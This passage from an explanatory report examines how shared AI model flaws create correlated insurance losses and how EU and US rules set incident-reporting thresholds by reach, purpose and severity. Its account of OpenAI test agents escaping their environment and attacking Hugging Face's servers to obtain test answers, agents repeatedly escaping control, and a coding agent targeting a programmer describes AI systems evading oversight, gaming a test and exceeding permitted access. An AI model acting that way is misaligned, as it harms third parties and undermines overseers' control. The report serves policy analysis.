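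Now suppose all 10,000 firms use the same model and its one serious flaw appears, on average, once a century. Each firm's risk is still 1% a year, and the insurer's average cost is still $100 million a year. But when the flaw appears, all the firms make claims in the same year, which insurers call accumulation. The insurer then owes $10 billion, as much as it collects in 83 years. Adding customers doesn't help, because twice as many firms would pay twice the premiums and make twice the claims.

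A hurricane can also cause many claims at once, but insurers can limit their losses by insuring houses in several regions and buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Spreading policies across regions gives less protection against a flawed model. Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* that, according to the reinsurance broker, failures in widely used models could spread quickly and cause losses in many industries and countries at once. A reinsurer that had spread its business across many insurers might then receive claims from all of them.

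In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Most threats, such as a chatbot that invents facts, can fit ordinary insurance because one company's loss is largely independent of another's. They considered only one threat a truly new problem for insurers, which is dependence on a few model providers. They found no product that covers the combined losses when one of these providers fails, and they argue that no customer would pay a premium high enough to cover those losses.

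Losses can accumulate even if no model changes. Trout and colleagues give the example of a court ruling that makes companies liable for a kind of AI error they had not expected to pay for. Every insured company that makes such errors could then face claims. Unforeseen changes in the law helped bring parts of the US liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s.

### How large could an accumulated loss be?

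The Decoder reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the insurance industry could handle a single loss of $400 million, but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims from one AI provider's error. Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge* gives the single loss as $400 million or $500 million, caused by one company's misfiring agent.

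The comparison depends on the size of each of the 10,000 claims, which neither account gives. At $40,000 each, they would total $400 million, the amount Kalinich says the industry can absorb. At $10 million each, they would total $100 billion.

Kalinich is also one of the many contributors to AIUC's report, in which Trout and colleagues describe a $100 billion scenario. In its worst case, an AI disaster does about that much direct damage, and the economic slowdown that follows costs the United States several trillion dollars of output over five years. The slowdown could come from insurers withdrawing cover, businesses halting their use of AI, new regulation or investors selling their holdings. Trout and colleagues assume the $100 billion figure as a starting point and don't estimate how likely the scenario is. Rosanes also calls it a scenario, not a forecast, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability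 as agent risks multiply*.

Trout and colleagues' main precedent is the attacks of September 11, 2001, after which insurers stopped covering terrorism. This halted construction projects and grounded airliners until the US government intervened. By the report's figures, the loss of life and property came to $56 billion in today's money, and the total, including lost output, came to about $150 billion, less than three times as much. In the AI scenario, the total is at least 20 times the direct damage. Trout and colleagues think the damage after 2001 could have been considerably worse without government help, and that the US economy now depends heavily on AI investment. These are reasons to expect a larger multiple than in 2001, but they don't show that it would be 20.

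They expect private insurers to offer some cover for AI catastrophes costing less than $50 billion, but almost none for larger ones.

Most publishers of such scenarios would profit if companies bought more insurance. AIUC sells insurance for AI agents, and Aon earns money by arranging policies. Gallagher Re wrote its white paper with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Testudo (Mixides, 2026), and Testudo sells AI liability insurance. *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns* (Araullo, 2026) reports that Armilla, another insurance seller, helped with a report from the broker Lockton Re. Armilla's co-founder says in the article that the only question about a systemic AI event is when it will happen. Araullo also mentions a study for the European Systemic Risk Board, a public body that doesn't sell insurance. That study warns that a few dominant AI providers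 create single points of failure.

The sellers may be right despite their interest in the answer, but there is little claims experience to check them against. None of the products that Leung and colleagues examined has a published record of how its claims developed. Armilla and AIUC had offered theirs for less than two policy years. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018 but doesn't publish its losses at that level of detail. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, also finds that public loss data on AI agents is limited. Zhu notes that cyber insurers had the same problem at first and used scenarios and maps of shared dependencies until they had more claims to study.

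Kalinich told the US Senate that insurers can use data from similar risks for many uses of AI, but lack the history to price some important risks with confidence, such as invented facts in professional work (Kalinich, 2025, *Testimony of Kevin Kalinich*).

### What do insurers refuse to cover?

Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to exclude injury and property damage from generative AI by adding a standard clause to general business liability policies. Verisk, which writes standard forms for the industry, drafted the clause. Tom's Hardware reports that W. R. Berkley went further, excluding "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which could apply even if AI played only a minor part in a product. Leung and colleagues also list filings by AIG and Great American. AIG told regulators that it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions but wanted the option in case claims increased.

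These exclusions are weak evidence that insurers expect one flaw to cause thousands of claims. The law firm Fenwick says that insurers also cite how opaque AI systems are and how hard it is to model the resulting losses. An insurer might exclude AI for those reasons even if every loss were independent.

Other insurers are adding cover. Where a product or exclusion had a visible position on a threat, Leung and colleagues classed 53% of the positions as covering the threat, 20% as excluding it, and the rest as unclear. They used public descriptions, so these figures reflect what insurers advertise rather than what they would pay.

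Many insurance policies don't mention AI. Trout and colleagues say that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in such policies as of March 2026. An insurer might therefore discover only after a flaw appeared that its cyber, professional liability and directors' policies all covered the resulting losses.

Where insurers do cover agents, they limit the risk of many claims at once mainly by excluding large outages at model providers and capping each policy at tens of millions of dollars. A company with such a policy might recover the cost of a refund offer its chatbot made up, but get nothing for the loss that would be hardest to prepare for, a failure at its model provider that also costs thousands of others money.

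### Does it matter that the cause is AI?

In *How AI-fuelled cyberattacks could drive a new wave of risk clustering*, Snape reports that Xavier Marguinaud and Isaac Guasch of the insurer Tokio Marine HCC think AI could make a large cyber disaster worse but is unlikely to be its only trigger. They think the diversity of companies' systems and how well companies can recover matter more than AI. Marguinaud says the insurer's risk models don't need special calibration for AI, since in most documented cases it speeds up or enlarges familiar kinds of attack.

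A specialist named Berninger said in Actuarial Review that language models don't affect a thousand organisations at once, but added that if an attacker who could carry out ten attacks a week can now carry out 100, the result could start to look like accumulation.

These remarks concern criminals who use AI, not companies that depend on a flawed model. An attacker has to break into each company separately, while the bookkeeping model misreads every firm's invoices without any extra effort. But diversification and recovery would also limit the damage from the flawed model. If half of the 3,000 firms used a model that could read the dates, half as many returns would be wrong. If every firm kept its original invoices and had an accountant who could correct the returns within a week, the average loss might be a few hundred dollars instead of a large fine.

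The evidence so far gives some support to the less alarming view. Trout and colleagues know of no attack on a weakness common to all models that has caused a major loss, and security researchers found most of the documented vulnerabilities before criminals exploited them on a large scale. Developers also replace models every few months, which gives a hidden flaw less time to cause losses than a substance like asbestos had. But agents have only recently begun to move money and change records on a large scale, so this evidence covers a short period.

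Leung and colleagues suggest that the problem would look smaller than insurers fear if a serious failure at a provider caused losses at many companies without much disruption to the insurance market. The GPT-4o update isn't evidence of this, because it mainly affected people chatting with ChatGPT, few of whom would have had an insured loss. Insurers could learn something without waiting for a failure if they knew how many of their customers depend on the same provider, but Trout and colleagues say nobody systematically tracks this.

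## How do laws and incident rules weigh numbers affected against gravity?

Most rules on harm from AI don't weigh the number of people affected against the gravity of the harm. They apply once a service has enough users, a system has a certain purpose, or a single incident does enough damage. Rules that count users can exclude a lethal model used in a few hospitals, and small losses to millions of people don't trigger rules that count deaths. The European Union's incident rules for banks come closer to using both dimensions, with separate thresholds for customers, duration and cost.

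Two hypothetical flaws help show what each rule would catch. The first is in a chatbot with 200 million monthly users, 60 million of them in the EU. The chatbot tells users they can pay household bills a few days later than they actually can. As a result, one user in 1,000 pays a $15 late fee each month, so 200,000 people lose a total of $3 million a month.

The second flaw is in a model that sets drip rates for patients in 15 hospitals. The model misreads the units in a rare type of record, and eight patients in six hospitals die over half a year before anyone sees a connection.

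### Rules that count users

The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. ChatGPT's search function reached that threshold, and ChatGPT became a "very large online search engine" on August 31, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the service's risks, including those to minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. It must also undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data, Vermeulen and Lemoine explain.

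The number of users decides only who has these duties. Gravity comes in later, when the company assesses its risks.

The billing chatbot has enough EU users to meet the threshold, but the Act would cover it only if it also counted as a platform or search engine. Even ChatGPT's status under the Act is partly unsettled. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI may have to assess the chat function as a system related to search, but it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate it in its own right. If the Act did cover the billing chatbot, its maker could thoroughly assess risks to elections and children and still miss the late fees. The drip-rate model has far too few users to meet the threshold, regardless of how many patients it kills.

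### Rules that depend on the purpose

The EU's AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk based on what they are for. One category covers products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and machinery. The other covers listed uses in eight areas, including critical infrastructure, employment, policing and essential services. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list is exhaustive, and only a system's intended purpose determines whether the list covers it. A hiring tool therefore has the same status whether it screens applicants for ten jobs a year or screens a million applicants.

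A provider can claim an exemption if the system does only a minor task, such as preparing files for someone else to assess, and does not profile people. Adding a human reviewer does not by itself qualify a system for an exemption. A reviewer can greatly reduce consequence severity, as the payroll clerk did, but the Act requires human oversight of all high-risk systems and does not class a system as safer for having it.

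These rules do not apply yet. Most of the Act took effect on August 2, 2026, but amendments that entered into force a week earlier postponed the high-risk requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the delay covers only the classification rules, requirements and obligations in one chapter, and most other duties kept their dates.

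The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, and a single death counts as one. This requirement is in a different chapter, but it covers few systems until the classification rules take effect.

The drip-rate model is a medical device, so the Act's high-risk requirements will cover it from August 2028. Medical-device law already requires manufacturers to report deaths, although someone first has to suspect that the device contributed. The billing chatbot isn't high-risk under either route, because nobody sells it for a listed purpose.

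The amendments also narrowed the meaning of "safety component", which decides whether many systems in machines and infrastructure are high-risk. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software meant solely for convenience, efficiency or better performance does not have one. In a lift, the definition would cover software that stops the doors closing on a passenger but not software that shortens the wait. A control-room model sold only to cut a grid's running costs might also fall outside the high-risk category, even if one wrong command could do great damage.

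Another amendment bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It has applied since December 2, 2026, and covers systems designed to make such material as well as those that foreseeably make it and lack reasonable safeguards. The regulation lists "abuse at scale" as one reason for the ban but sets no minimum number of victims, so a regulator could act against a product like Grok without first counting millions of images.

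### A rule that mixes capability and reach

Some of the AI Act's duties apply to models rather than the products built on them. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. A model falls into this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can also designate a model it judges to have equivalent capabilities or impact.

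For that decision, the Commission considers technical criteria such as the model's size, training data, test results and access to tools. It also considers the number of registered end users, for which the Act sets no threshold, and whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market. The Act presumes that this impact is high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

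This is the closest the Act comes to combining the dimensions, but it gives no formula. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, attributes systemic risks to "particularly high capabilities", but lists significant market impact due to reach as an alternative. A regulator could therefore treat reach as a risk in itself or mainly as a sign that a capable model is in wide use.

Ten thousand business users is a low number for a popular model. A small model that 10,000 dental practices used to write appointment reminders would meet the presumption, although its worst mistake might cause a missed check-up. The drip-rate model has at most 15 business users, one for each hospital.

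The model behind the billing chatbot would probably have systemic risk under this test, but a $15 fee is not a serious incident, so the model's provider would not have to report it. If the hospitals' supplier had built its product on a model with systemic risk, the deaths could be reportable, but the model's provider might never hear of them.

### Rules that count the damage from one incident

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive of AI laws, defines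 four kinds of incident:

- harm from a "catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) that results in death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

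A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escaping its developer's or user's control; or, with no meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

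The threshold therefore combines breadth and severity into a total. Fifty-one serious injuries meet it just as 51 deaths do, but 50 deaths do not meet it unless property damage exceeds $1 billion. The two limits also imply that one casualty is equivalent to about $20 million in property damage.

By contrast, a single injury is enough in cases of loss of control or stolen weights. The legislature presumably found these failures alarming regardless of the number of victims.

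Neither imaginary flaw would be reportable. The late fees would take almost 28 years to reach $1 billion, and they are not a single incident. The eight hospital deaths are too few, and even 800 probably wouldn't count, because misreading a unit is not one of the listed kinds of conduct. A model made only to set drip rates is also unlikely to have needed 10²⁶ operations.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Amendments she signed in March 2026 align it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York's reporting deadline is shorter, however. Developers there will have 72 hours to disclose an incident,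 according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A shorter deadline doesn't help with either imaginary flaw if the incident isn't reportable. Illinois has also passed a law with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

#### The attack that California's law didn't cover

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, essentially to steal the answers. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that about 1,200 agents found a message board connected with the plan and 700 joined the attack. At a state hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold"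 for reporting under SB 53. The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators.

California's list of conduct includes cyberattacks without human oversight, and the agents had apparently escaped control. The incident presumably didn't qualify because it caused no death or injury and less than $1 billion in damage. The Medicare breach in June would have failed to qualify for the same reason.

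Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks that can inform later laws. A threshold that excludes hundreds of agents breaking into another company's servers is too high for that purpose. Ziosi and colleagues say California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

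After the attack, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). On November 16, the state sued the company over this and similar incidents under a general law against unfair and unlawful business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). According to the complaint, OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. Mandatory reports might have supplied that information.

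### Several thresholds at once

Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU report computer failures under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). According to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), DORA's thresholds include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours, effects in at least two EU countries, and a cost of more than €100,000. Firms must also assess incidents with the same root cause as a group.

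DORA doesn't cover household chatbots or hospitals, but its thresholds are a useful comparison. The late fees would exceed the limits for clients, duration and cost. The drip-rate flaw affected too few people to reach the 100,000-client limit, but it lasted half a year, and compensation for eight deaths would almost certainly cost more than €100,000. Grouping incidents matters in both cases, because one late fee is trivial and one unexplained death in a hospital may look like bad luck.

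| Rule | Trigger | Late fees among 200 million users | Eight deaths in 15 hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly EU users of a platform or search engine | Covers the company if the chatbot qualifies, but may miss the flaw | Not covered |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Listed purpose or regulated product | Not covered | Covered from August 2028 |
| AI Act, systemic risk | Capability, or impact through reach | Probably covers the model, but the flaw isn't reportable | Covered only if the underlying model qualifies |
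| SB 53 (RAISE is similar) | Mainly over 50 casualties or $1 billion in one incident of a listed kind | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| DORA's thresholds, if they applied | Clients, duration, countries and cost | Over the limits for clients, duration and cost | Over the limits for duration and cost |

DORA's thresholds were written for banks, so the hospital flaw would be reportable because of how long it lasted and how much it cost, not because people died. A version for AI would need a threshold for injuries. Low thresholds also produce many reports, since €100,000 is a small loss for a large bank.

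### Testing the criteria on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues wanted to know whether reporting criteria detect the incidents they are meant to catch. They drew up eight criteria from AI laws and from rules in fields such as public health, finance and nuclear safety, and applied them in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it is military?
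3. Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it? Any of these escalates the incident at once, even if nobody has been harmed.
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. Has it done a recognised kind of harm, and is that harm severe or catastrophic?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
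7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

An incident can end in one of three ways. "Escalate" means that it needs international coordination, "alert" that countries should share information or offer support, and "discard" that it needs no international response. Gomez and colleagues then worked through ten cases, asking what the evidence available at different times would have led an assessor to decide:

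| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Grok users made sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate |
| Chatbot conversations contributed to psychological harm | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-generated fake news | Escalate |
| A network of websites seeded chatbots' training data with propaganda | Escalate |
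| Researchers found 1.5 million access tokens exposed on Moltbook, a platform for agents | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Police disrupted an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed | Discard |
| A military used AI to choose targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a user who later attacked a school | Discard |

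The criteria worked best when one severe event had a clear cause, as in the espionage case. The Grok images and the psychological harm were harder to assess because a single image or conversation was not severe enough to escalate, and nobody could tell whether a person would have come to harm without a particular conversation. Both cases escalated only because the fourth criterion allowed an assessor to consider individual images or conversations as a group.

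SB 53's catastrophic threshold counts only the damage from "a single incident", so it doesn't add up harms across incidents. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk mentions effects that spread at scale, but Gomez and colleagues found no working method in the Act for detecting patterns of harm. Under either law, a million small harms can therefore be treated as separate cases that nobody has to report.

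#### How firm are the results?

Some of the results depend on judgement. Escalation at the fifth criterion requires severe harm, but by the numerical descriptions on Gomez and colleagues' severity scale, neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm reached that level in any single category. Both scored one level lower in several categories, and the scale has no rule for combining them. Both cases escalated because the researchers judged the combined harm to be severe, and another assessor might have disagreed. The researchers also tested criteria they had designed themselves, on a small sample of ten incidents.

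The paper mistakenly describes about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users as showing signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The OpenAI figure it used covers only psychosis and mania.

This scheme has no separate criterion for breadth. Gomez and colleagues considered the size of the affected population and decided that it belongs in the severity rating. This is workable for deciding whether to call another government, but it merges breadth with severity, as other severity scales do. They also left out the affected sector, reasoning that equally severe incidents deserve the same response in any sector.

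If the severity levels are those in the MIT rubric described earlier, both imaginary flaws would be "substantial", one level below severe. The late fees cross borders, so they would probably lead to an alert. But if all 15 hospitals are in one country, the assessor might discard the flaw that caused eight deaths. That result makes sense for a framework about international coordination, but a national health regulator couldn't copy the framework unchanged.

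One difficulty with grouping is deciding when a group ends. At $3 million a month, the late fees would pass $100 million, the lower limit for "severe", in the 34th month. An assessor would therefore escalate them if incidents were grouped over three years, but never if they were grouped over one.

Someone also has to notice that the cases share a cause. Each of the six hospitals saw only one or two deaths, and the supplier may have known about none of them. Gomez and colleagues found a similar split for most kinds of AI incident. The developer can see a model do something dangerous but can't see what happens afterwards, while the people who see the damage don't know what the model did. Gomez and colleagues consider this a reason for mandatory reporting, because developers have little incentive to volunteer what they see.

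#### Reporting before anyone is hurt

Rules for the gravest failures perhaps should not depend on the number of victims at all. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues argue for the same approach when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results.

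Their third criterion works this way, and would have led to escalation of the Hugging Face attack if the assessor judged that OpenAI had lost control of its agents. In SB 53, only the provision on models that deceive their developers applies without confirmed harm. Under the AI Act, a serious incident also requires harm, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights.

### Harms without a beginning or an end

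Incident reports normally record when something started, what went wrong and when it stopped. A continuing, low-level harm across a large population doesn't fit this format. Gomez and colleagues call this a "standing condition". Unlike a hazard, which may never hurt anyone, a standing condition is already doing harm. Their examples are psychological harm from chatbots, gradual manipulation and the slow decline of reliable information.

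The usual triggers for escalating an incident work badly for harms from chatbots. Chatbots have users in nearly every country, so these harms always meet the criteria for cross-border effects. Escalating every harm that meets those criteria would produce constant alerts that people learn to ignore, but if meeting them isn't enough, a regulator may never look at the harm.

Gomez and colleagues propose setting a tolerance for the harm and escalating when its rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally. Financial firms already handle fraud similarly. They expect some every month, compare it with a baseline and escalate when losses exceed an agreed limit. The Bank of England has firms decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable.

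Suppose that 80 of every 100,000 conversations with a chatbot reinforce a user's delusion, and that its developer must report any week in which the rate exceeds 100 per 100,000. If an update raises the rate to 130, the developer reports the change within days, without having to prove that any particular user was harmed. The flattering version of GPT-4o might have triggered such a report, but only if OpenAI had been measuring flattery.

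#### What would it take?

Before anyone could set tolerances, companies would have to agree on what to count and then measure it continuously. The signs of mental distress that OpenAI counts overlap with the "disempowerment potential" that Anthropic measures, but nobody can add the two up or compare them. Both companies have so far published only occasional studies. Gomez and colleagues warn that if regulators skip these steps, each developer will in effect choose its own baseline.

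The choice of baseline matters because a monitor that looks only for abnormal changes can miss a steady but unacceptable level of harm. If a chatbot has always harmed one user in 1,000, the monitor will not flag this. It can also miss a slow deterioration. A rate that rises 2% a month never looks abnormal compared with the previous month, but after a year it is 27% higher. Gomez and colleagues would also report when harm in a given category crosses a fixed threshold, which catches both problems if the threshold is low enough.

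A limit on the rate would still not account for growth in exposure breadth. If the chatbot's users triple while 80 conversations in 100,000 still go wrong, three times as many people are harmed, but the unchanged rate does not trigger the limit. Regulators would need to set a second limit on the total number of cases or lower the permitted rate as the chatbot grows.

The method suits the billing chatbot much better than the hospitals. With 200,000 late fees a month, even a 5% increase is easy to detect. Eight deaths in six months are too few for a reliable baseline, and a hospital should not tolerate any fatal overdoses. Investigating the first suspicious death would do more good there.

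### Do reach criteria cost too much?

Rules based on numbers of users can cover models that couldn't do much damage, such as the model that writes reminders for 10,000 dental practices. If the Commission designated that model, its provider would have to look for systemic risks that the model almost certainly doesn't have. California's legislature tried to avoid this by limiting SB 53 to the most advanced models, and said it wanted to spare smaller companies that aren't at the frontier.

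According to the regulation amending the EU's AI Act, late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments made compliance more burdensome than expected. Raposo (2026) goes further in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, arguing that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the amendments mostly bought time. These complaints concern rules triggered by a system's purpose, not its number of users, but they are still a reason to be careful with any new category, including one for widely used models.

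Another objection is that focusing on reach may distract regulators from dangerous capabilities. A regulator that received 5,000 reports of mild harm a month and spent ten minutes on each would need about five full-time staff to read them. A report of stolen model weights might wait in the same queue. If systemic risk comes mainly from what the most capable models can do, as *Recital 111* suggests, those staff might be better employed testing such models.

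How much this matters depends on the duties that wide reach triggers. The Digital Services Act requires a company to assess its own risks and pay for an audit, so a regulator doesn't have to read a report for every bad answer. A monitor with a tolerance would produce a report only when something changed. Reports of stolen model weights and loss of control could go into a separate queue. Ziosi and colleagues list how to triage incident information among the choices California has to make early.

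The distraction argument also has little support so far from California, where SB 53 has no reach criterion. The state overlooked the Hugging Face attack because the law set its damage threshold too high for an attack by highly capable agents to count, not because staff were busy with mild harms to millions of people.

A better argument for keeping the criteria separate is that a single score averaging reach and capability could rank the dental-reminder model above a little-used model that can break into other companies' servers. With separate triggers, the first model might need only a yearly check for common errors, while the second would need security tests before anyone used it.
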